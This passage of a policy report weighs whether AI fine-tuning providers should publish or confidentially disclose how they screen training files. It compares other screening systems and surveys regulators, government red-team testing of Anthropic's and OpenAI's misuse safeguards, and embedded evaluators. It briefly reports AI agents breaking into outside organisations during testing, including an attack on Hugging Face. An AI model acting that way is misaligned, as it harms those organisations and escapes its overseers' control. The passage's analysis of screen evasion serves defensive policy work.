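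Bickert (2018) wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that Facebook was publishing the guidelines so that people would understand where it drew the line and experts could suggest improvements. She didn't explain why workarounds no longer worried her. The leak may have made the decision easier, because anyone looking for a workaround had been able to read the Guardian's extracts for almost a year.

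Bickert gave no figures on evasion. Later figures would have been hard to interpret, because publishing the guidelines was only one of several changes that could have made rule-breaking posts more or less common. Facebook had over 40% more reviewers than a year earlier, was trying to automate more of the work, and introduced appeals against the removal of individual posts at the same time as it published the guidelines.

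The release also covered only the rules that Facebook's reviewers apply, not the classifiers that pick out suspicious posts or the thresholds at which they act. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, was still asking the company to explain how it set those thresholds.

### Facebook's secret list

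Facebook also kept a secret list of "dangerous" people and organisations. It banned them from the platform and limited what everyone else could say about them. In 2020, a user posted a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, meaning to criticise Donald Trump, and Facebook removed the post. Facebook treated any quotation from a listed person as support unless the post made clear that it wasn't, but it hadn't published this rule. In *Nazi quote* (2021), the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. It argued that rules restricting speech must be public so that people can follow them, and recommended that Facebook publish the list, or at least examples from it.

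According to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*, the company replied in February 2021 that it first had to be confident that publication wouldn't help people get around its enforcement or endanger its employees. But it agreed to define terms such as "praise" and "support", and added those definitions to Facebook's public rules in June.

The list itself leaked in October 2021. The Intercept's *Revealed* reproduced a copy with over 4,000 entries and only minor redactions, along with instructions for moderators. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the Intercept that the company was working in "an adversarial space" and that secrecy limited its legal risks and prevented groups from getting around the rules. Facebook had also claimed that publication would endanger its staff, but it gave the Intercept no details of any specific threat.

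Nearly 1,000 entries, a little under a quarter of Facebook's list, were marked as coming from a US government sanctions list. The sanctions list is public, so keeping Facebook's list secret can't have hidden much about those names, but it did hide the cases in which Facebook had used its own judgement.

Outsiders quickly used the leak to look for faults in the list. Legal experts who reviewed it for the Intercept thought it treated Muslim regions and communities much more harshly than American right-wing militias. Facebook denied giving the militias special treatment and said it classified groups by their behaviour. Some entries, including an Iranian tractor manufacturer, were hard to justify as dangers to anyone.

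In Ethiopia, Oromo users learned that Facebook had listed the Oromo Liberation Army as a "violent non-state actor". Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reported claims that Facebook was also silencing activists who didn't belong to the group, and that some people couldn't mention its name. Yet the leaked rules allowed users to praise the peaceful activities of groups in that category. If the complaints were accurate, users could now see that Facebook was restricting more speech than its own rules required.

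Nobody seems to have measured whether listed groups evaded Facebook more often after the leak. The company, which renamed itself Meta that month, kept making the same argument. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Meta's David Tessler told a Canadian committee that Meta doesn't publish the entire list because its opponents try to "game the system" and it has to protect its staff. When the Oversight Board returned to the subject in 2024, Meta said that publishing the list, or even notifying the groups on it, could weaken enforcement and put employees at risk. The example in the Board's account of this argument is about legal risk rather than evasion, as some groups had sued after discovering that they were on the list.

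Meta would have had a good reason to mention any evidence that the leak had helped banned groups, and the fact that it didn't counts slightly against a large effect. But Meta may have had such evidence and preferred not to explain it, or it may never have looked.

### The Oversight Board's compromise

After a feasibility assessment, Meta declined the recommendation to publish the list, according to a tracker from the Oversight Board. In 2024, the Board said that if Meta kept refusing, it should at least explain how it chooses names and publish the number of entries in each tier, along with how many it had added and removed in the past year. The Board also suggested giving researchers access to data while keeping the list confidential. Meta had already let the Board study the names in the most restricted tier without making them public.

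Meta hesitated to publish even the totals because, according to the campaign group SMEX, it argued that people could misinterpret figures about a list they hadn't seen. This is partly right, since people can't tell from a total whether the names on a list belong there. However, they hadn't seen the list because Meta refused to publish it.

The Board's 2024 opinion was mainly about Meta's rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed every post that used the word to describe a listed person. It thought the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, and it accepted that many of the posts weren't meant as praise. The public guidelines reflected the rule only in an example, which Meta deleted in December 2023 while telling moderators to keep enforcing the rule.

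This kind of secrecy does little to stop a determined extremist, who can learn the rule from one removal and choose another word. A journalist can learn it the same way, but only after Meta has removed a report and put a severe "strike" on the journalist's account. The Board used its access to the internal rule to propose a narrower one. Under its proposal, the word alone wouldn't justify removal, but Meta could still remove a post that also showed a weapon, for instance.

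Published definitions don't guarantee good decisions either. In January 2022, seven months after Facebook publicly defined "praise", an Indian newspaper posted on Facebook that the Taliban had announced girls' schools would reopen. Two reviewers in turn decided that the post praised the Taliban, even though the public rules allowed news reporting. The post then went into a queue for possible mistakes, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta restored it only after the Oversight Board chose the case, according to the Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022). The public rules at least let outsiders argue that the decision was wrong.

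### Twitter's ranking code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter, now called X, published the code for much of its recommendation system, which decides the order of posts in a user's feed. It left out anything it thought would weaken its defences against "bad actors" if published, including its work against child sexual exploitation and manipulation. It also withheld its training data and trained models.

Twitter published its ranking system but not its abuse screen. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He found that for most types of rule violation, Twitter withheld even the code for training its classifiers, because it worried that people would use the code to game the system. The release therefore can't show what happens when a company publishes an abuse screen, though people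 sometimes cite it as an example of radical openness.

Narayanan thought that the most important disclosure was the formula for ranking posts. Twitter's models predict how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, and the formula gives each reaction a weight:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

Twitter had to publish the weights separately from its code because it adjusts them often and stores them elsewhere. It had already changed the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote. A fine-tuning provider could have the same problem with its pass thresholds. If it published its code and then changed a threshold without saying so, the code would still be accurate, but customers could no longer use it to work out which files would pass.

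The formula was also of limited use without the models, because nobody outside the company could calculate a particular post's score. Narayanan thought it was too early to tell whether the release would make gaming easier. He argued that a platform can detect gaming and adjust its system, but that this would be harder for Twitter, which had let many engineers go.

Those job cuts would make any later change in manipulation difficult to explain, because a smaller staff could have allowed more of it whether or not Twitter had published anything. Twitter had also dismissed the team that studied its algorithms and nearly ended outside research by restricting access to its data. That team and the outside researchers were the people best placed to measure the effects of publication.

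Twitter invited the public to suggest improvements and to report security problems through a bug bounty program. At the time, it was still building the tools to bring suggestions into its internal code. There seems to be no public record of how many suggestions it adopted or whether any reduced abuse.

### SpamAssassin's public rules

SpamAssassin is a free email filter that volunteers have developed in the open since 2001. It applies hundreds of small tests to each message, and each test adds or subtracts points. By default, the filter marks a message as spam if its total reaches 5 points. The tests, points and threshold are all public, and spammers can privately run the program on a draft as many times as they like. A fine-tuning provider would have to release both its classifier and its threshold to disclose as much.

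The filter has stayed in use for over two decades, so complete openness evidently doesn't make a screen worthless. But spammers don't know everything about any one installation. Each owner can change the points and the threshold, and can train part of the filter on mail its users have received. The filter can also look up a sender in shared lists of known spammers, so rewriting the message isn't always enough. This design fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, with the local training acting as a weak key.

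Outsiders contribute to repairs. Volunteers run proposed rules over their own sorted collections of spam and legitimate mail, and the project uses the results to decide which rules to keep and how many points each should have. These tests may show that an old rule has stopped catching much spam, but they can't show why. Spammers may have read the rule, noticed that their messages weren't arriving, or moved on to a different product.

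The effect of publication is especially hard to isolate here because SpamAssassin's rules were public from the start, so there is no earlier period of secrecy to compare. Much of the world's email has also moved to large providers with private filters. Spammers may put most of their effort into beating those filters, which would partly explain why SpamAssassin has survived.

### DNA screening and selective disclosure

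Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous toxin or virus. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers, found that this software often failed to recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's developers and worked with them on improvements. The updated software detected on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

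The researchers ran the whole test on computers and didn't make the redesigned proteins, so the result doesn't show how many would have been dangerous.

*Science* published the general finding. The sensitive data and methods went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking for them and why. How much each applicant can see depends on how hazardous the material is, an arrangement called tiered access.

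This is the only one of the four cases with a measured improvement in detection after somebody shared a weakness. Detection improved because the developers were told privately before the public knew, so the case supports sharing weaknesses with defenders but provides little evidence about publishing them. Nobody seems to have measured whether the article led to more attempts at evasion, or whether withholding the details prevented any. Screening companies would struggle to count such attempts because they don't recognise the orders that get past them.

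### How fine-tuning compares

The four systems differ from fine-tuning screening, and from one another, in ways that affect how much harm publishing the rules would do. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| System | How fast the owner can change a rule | How cheap probing is | Harm from one success | Whether outsiders can help repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's moderation | Quickly on paper, more slowly across languages | Cheap, though repeated violations bring penalties | Usually small, sometimes serious | Yes, by criticising definitions and decisions |
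| Twitter's ranking | Very quickly for the weights | Cheap, but the results are hard to read | Usually small | Partly, because they have the code but not the models |
| SpamAssassin | Quickly, but each installation needs the update | Free and private | Usually tiny | Yes, by writing and testing rules |
| DNA screening | Slowly if the software needs redesigning | Expensive if suppliers check their customers | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, but only a few specialists |
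| Fine-tuning screening | At once for a threshold, slowly for a classifier | Cheap if rejected jobs are free and accounts stay open | Serious, because one model can give many harmful answers | They can find faults but can't test a repair |

Publishing a rule is less risky for a provider that can change it quickly. Facebook has to explain each change to thousands of reviewers in many languages, and in the Taliban case the Oversight Board found that Meta had missed its own deadline for translating changes to the policy. A fine-tuning provider can change a threshold without that delay, but a mistaken decision to publish a classifier would be harder to reverse.

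Fine-tuning screening is closer to Facebook's moderation than to DNA screening in how easily people can probe it, at least on services that don't charge for rejected files or close accounts. People could already piece together Facebook's rules from the posts it removed, so publishing the rules mostly saved them that work. The same may be true of a fine-tuning service that names the violated category whenever it rejects a file.

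The harm from one success is where the comparison with spam fails. If publication doubles the share of messages that get past a filter, a spammer can expect roughly twice as many readers, however many messages he sends. Somebody attacking a fine-tuning service may need only one model, so the relevant figure is the chance of succeeding at least once:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^(number of attempts)

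Suppose that publication doubles the success rate of each attempt from 5% to 10%, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. (The rates are invented.)

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success without publication | With publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 50 | 92% | 99.5% | 7 points |

Publishing the rules helps attackers most when they have about ten attempts. Whether or not the rules are published, an attacker with one attempt will probably fail and one with 50 will probably succeed. A provider that allows unlimited attempts therefore gains little by hiding its rules, and one that closes accounts after the first or second failure can publish them with less risk. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer attempts than the table shows to reach a high chance of success.

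With DNA screening, even the 5 extra points in the first row are a strong reason to withhold details, because one success could start an epidemic. Harm from a fine-tuned model is usually easier to limit, because the provider can watch how the customer uses the model and switch it off. But if the model's answers could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider's decision about publication becomes more like the one the DNA researchers faced.

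Outsiders need to be able to test their changes to help repair a screen. Anyone with an email address receives spam, so SpamAssassin's volunteers can collect thousands of examples and see at once whether a new rule catches them. Few people outside the providers have a collection of malicious fine-tuning files, and even those who do can't install a proposed rule on a company's screen to see how many legitimate jobs it would refuse. They could still criticise published definitions, as people did with Facebook's, and a researcher with a few good examples could show that a screen misses them. But they would need the provider's cooperation to find out whether a repair works, as the DNA researchers had from the developers of the screening software.

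## Confidential disclosure to regulators and government testers

A provider can also show its screen to a government body that is bound not to publish the details. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some AI companies to give safety information to authorities, and government testers in Britain and the United States have worked with safeguards that the public can't see. These arrangements are poorly suited to fine-tuning screens, and some may not cover them at all.

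### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, the companies that develop the models and put them on the market) to document certain information for the authorities and for businesses that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers must publish much less, mainly a summary of the model's training content, which wouldn't reveal how a company screens customers' files.

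Companies with the most advanced models have extra safety duties and can sign a code of practice to show that they meet them. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office full versions of their safety framework and their report on each model. If a signatory has to publish a summary, it may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The pass threshold for fine-tuning screening could be removed for either reason.

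The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. *Recital 167* adds public and national security to the interests they should protect. *Article 75* allows a national authority that can't get the information it needs to check a high-risk AI system to request it through the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The national authority is then bound by the same duty of confidence.

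### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, instead starts with a duty to publish. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

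SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require it to send the full text to the state. A developer could remove a pass threshold from its framework on public safety grounds, and state officials might never see the number.

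California receives two other kinds of document in confidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Both are exempt from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. Neither would normally describe how a developer screens customers' training files.

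SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. An employee who knew that a company's screen was failing to catch dangerous biology data might be able to report it without publishing anything. These reports can't replace regular inspection, because they depend on an employee being worried enough to make one.

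New York's RAISE Act copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, including the five-year retention period. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the original act, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive summaries of internal risks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. The bill also lets the office consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send in their safety frameworks. New York could therefore ask for details that California leaves with the company, although the bill doesn't specify that the frameworks must be unredacted.

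| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Technical documentation, signatories' frameworks and model reports, answers to requests | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same as California, with power to require more |
| Grounds for removing material from public versions | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same as California |
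| Who holds the full safety framework | The company and the AI Office | The company | The company, unless the office asks for it |
| Protection for what the government holds | A legal duty to protect trade secrets and security | Need-to-know access to internal-use reports, exemption from records requests | Access for authorised staff, exemption from records requests |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US law firm DWT warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that both state laws could face a federal challenge.

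### Whether these laws reach a fine-tuning screen

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention fine-tuning only in their rules for counting the computing power used to develop a model. They could still cover some screening indirectly, because both define deploying a model to include making it available to others for "modification". A company that lets customers fine-tune a frontier model arguably does that, so its published framework might have to address the risk from fine-tuning.

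The risk would also have to be catastrophic, which both laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few routes such as expert help with a biological weapon. A screen for weapons data could count as a safeguard against this. Screening for hate, harassment or political propaganda almost certainly wouldn't, although customers complain about those refusals too.

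DWT reads the RAISE Act as excluding companies that only host someone else's model. SB 53 defines a developer the same way, so the same reading should apply in California. Neither law therefore appears to require Microsoft to explain how it screens fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI counts as their developer. The security case for keeping that screening secret is among the strongest. Microsoft may count as a frontier developer because of models it trains, but its duties would then concern those models.

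The EU's position on hosts is similar in practice. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treated a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on a few hundred examples uses far less. The AI Office could still question the original developer about a fine-tuning screen if the screen mattered to the model's systemic risks.

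### The Commission's information requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them the same month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

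Lawyers describe the requests' legal force differently. Mondaq dates them 29 August and calls such requests legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring them or giving misleading answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, but a company that does can be fined for misleading the regulator. For general-purpose models, companies seem to risk a fine either way.

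In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office acted after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. This illustrates a limit of voluntary disclosure, since a regulator that relies on it gets only what a company chooses to send. However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

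The published accounts of the requests don't mention fine-tuning. The closest subject they mention is monitoring how people use models, and a company asked about that may or may not describe its training-data screen. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

### What government testers received

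The best evidence that confidential disclosure can improve a safeguard comes from voluntary testing, not from these laws. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test AI models.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the classifiers that guard its Claude models against misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and CAISI's work on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The table lists what the testers of misuse safeguards received.

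| Type of information or access | From Anthropic | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse |
| Design | Architecture of the safeguards and documented weaknesses | Details of the safeguards' design and unreleased prototypes |
| How the safeguards judged each attempt | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse |
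| Models | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Control over the defences | A choice of configurations | Selected safeguards and account bans switched off |

The information disclosed to government testers goes well beyond anything the four fine-tuning companies publish. On FAR.AI's scales for describing attackers, these testers could examine parts of a defence separately and see much more than a refusal.

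Anthropic and OpenAI both report fixing weaknesses. Anthropic patched some of them and improved its detection of disguised requests. It also restructured its safeguards after one discovery, because a narrow fix would have left related weaknesses in place. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reported weaknesses it fixed. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

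The companies are reporting on themselves and had good reason to choose examples that ended well. The government bodies confirm only part of their accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, does much the same. The judgement that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger also comes from OpenAI, which attributes it to AISI.

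Neither company mentions fine-tuning screening. The repairs suggest that testers with inside knowledge could also improve a screen, but screening requires checking whole training files and finished models, which these tests didn't cover.

OpenAI says the access let AISI find failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. If this is true, it supports sharing the details but keeping them confidential, because they helped skilled people find faults and would presumably help attackers do the same. But AISI received the details together with prototypes, altered settings, frequent meetings and freedom from bans. The results can't show how much of the advantage came from information a company might publish, such as definitions, and how much came from access it would never give the public.

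OpenAI says that by the end of the testing, developing an attack that worked against the whole system triggered many moderation flags. It expects the flags would usually get a real attacker banned, but AISI had the bans switched off, so the tests didn't measure how quickly OpenAI would have acted.

### Can a regulator judge what it receives?

If a regulator has nobody free to read a company's complete description of its screen, the company can't infer anything from getting no reply. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a report from the AFP news agency, gives the AI Office's staff as about 125. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives the total as 140 and reports that 40 of them work on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told AFP that the office had nowhere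 near enough staff. The office also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export controls, so even a well-staffed regulator can depend on another government's permission.

The Commission replies that it is building up its ability to test models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission is preparing its own secure environments for examining advanced models. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. These plans and powers don't yet show that the office can find faults in a safeguard.

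If the companies' accounts are right, AISI and CAISI have shown that government staff can do this work. They have the best testing record, but they worked under voluntary agreements and can't demand access, so a company could decline to show them its fine-tuning screen. The AI Office can demand access but has little public record of testing so far. It could hire or commission people with experience similar to that of AISI and CAISI staff.

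Regulators can find money more easily than expertise. New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its new office, so the office won't depend entirely on the state's budget. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI would also find one national regime easier to deal with than many state ones, but its point about expertise could still be right.

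Governments sometimes know more than AI companies about which information is dangerous. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early results from real conversations looked good. A fine-tuning provider may likewise need the government's help to decide which nuclear information its screen should catch.

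A regulator could also learn a lot about a screen without understanding every line of its design. Suppose the regulator secretly submitted 100 malicious test jobs, plus the 300 legitimate ones needed to check for a false-positive rate below 1%. At the average of $120 per fine-tuning job that Egler and colleagues reported, the 400 jobs would cost about $48,000. If the screen caught 56 of the malicious jobs, the regulator would know its detection rate on that type of job to within about 10 percentage points. Specialists such as AISI's would be most useful for the difficult part, which is assembling 100 realistic malicious jobs.

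### Leaks from the regulator

Every additional holder of a secret is another place from which somebody can steal it. Suppose that a company has a 2% chance each year of losing control of its screening criteria, and that each agency it tells has the same chance. The probability of at least one leak in a year is then:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^(number of holders)

The chance of a leak is 2% if only the company holds the details and almost 8% if three agencies hold them too. These rates are invented, and a badly protected agency could add much more risk than the others. The number of holders can grow without the company's agreement. For example, California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, though officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets. In New York, the office "may" consider those risks but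 is not required to.

The laws protect the files mainly by limiting who can read them. Exemptions from public records requests stop an attacker from obtaining them that way, and need-to-know rules reduce the number of employees who could leak them. These measures would not necessarily stop a hacker, and there is little public evidence about how well these offices protect the files.

California leaves the unredacted framework with the company, so no one can steal it from the state, but officials can't check it either. A better compromise may be for a company to show the most sensitive material on its own systems, without handing over a copy. Testers could study how Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers behaved, but neither company describes giving them the classifiers' weights to take away.

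The damage from a leak would also depend on what the regulator kept. A leaked threshold is easier to replace than a leaked classifier, and leaked overall error rates would do little harm. An office that kept only test results and inspected everything else at the company would therefore have much less worth stealing. Criteria kept inside the company can also leak, as Facebook's secret list did.

### A verdict the public can't check

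Under confidential disclosure, the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company. For example, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was working because it had forced AI companies to give information to regulators, but he declined to give AFP any details. He may be right, but outsiders have no way to check.

A regulator may be lenient because it wants to avoid a dispute with Washington over American companies, or because it depends on their goodwill for access to the next model. It might also accept a company's claims about secrecy too readily. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the AI Act, even though Article 78 exists to protect genuine secrets. If a company can label an embarrassing detection rate a trade secret, it can use the regulator's duty of confidence to protect its reputation as well as its screening.

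Government testers sometimes publish bad news. For example, AISI published work in which Davies, Winsor and colleagues got past the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But the researchers did this without OpenAI's help, so it doesn't show that AISI would be equally free to publish what it learned under a confidential agreement.

Penalties for lying provide some further protection. Both US state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A large developer that publicly exaggerated its screen's ability to catch weapons data might be liable, but the attorney general would first have to discover that the claim was false. A developer would avoid this liability if it published no claim about its screen.

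A regulator could also let people check more of its work without revealing the screening criteria by publishing the date of a test, how much access its staff had, the detection and false-positive rates, and the number of serious faults the provider had not yet fixed. The planned public reports are narrower. California's annual report, due from January 2027, will contain anonymised totals of safety incidents. New York's begins a year later and may include anything its office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could include screening results if the office collects them.

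## Disclosure to auditors and industry bodies, and publication after a delay

California's law lets a company keep the unredacted version of its safety framework to itself. Private auditors could fill this gap by reading the confidential material, checking the company's claims and reporting a conclusion. Companies can also share details with competitors through an industry body, or publish the details once they are out of date.

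### What the new rules let auditors see

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois' SB 315 the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, these developers, defined as in California's law, must hire an independent auditor every year. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including full versions of documents the company redacted for publication. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may forbid notes and copies.

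The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the company may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. An auditor might therefore check a pass threshold that no public official sees.

The audit covers whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require, which isn't the same as whether its safeguards work. If a company promises in its framework to check every fine-tuning file for weapons data, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does, even if the checks miss most of that data. If the framework doesn't mention fine-tuning, the auditor may have nothing to check on that subject. Illinois also copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, so screening for hate or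 harassment almost certainly falls outside the audit.

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. Auditors must tell the company what they didn't assess and where they lacked access or evidence. That would help readers judge an audit, but the law doesn't require auditors to give the report to anyone but the company. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law.

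The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor to assess them and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. The controls cover subjects including biological, chemical and cyber threats.

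On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027. Of the four fine-tuning companies compared earlier, only OpenAI signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, whose fine-tuning services will outlast OpenAI's, didn't sign.

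### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some details would help malicious people and others are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the details to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and some of the evidence. This reason for using evaluators applies equally well to fine-tuning screens.

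Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

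METR can't see customers' data. If a fine-tuning service applied the same restriction, evaluators could submit their own files but not read customers' files. They could measure the detection rate on known attacks, but they couldn't check whether the service was right to refuse a particular customer, which is what many people complaining on forums want to know.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

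*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

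NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says OpenAI can often approve a team's members and choose which employees they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Apollo has published support part of the criticism.

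Evaluators also need time. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

| Arrangement | What the outsider may see | What becomes public |
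|---|---|---|
| Illinois' SB 315 | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | A summary and a redacted report |
| California's AB 1405 | No guaranteed access, but the auditor must list the gaps | Nothing required |
| White House accord | No detailed terms | Nothing required; reports go to a board committee |
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR's findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
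| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |

None of the announcements mentions fine-tuning screens. OpenAI's first assessments concern how its models behave during training and internal use. The agreements show that evaluators can negotiate a right to publish while keeping secrets, but they don't yet show that evaluators would use that right to criticise a screen.

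### The company pays the auditor

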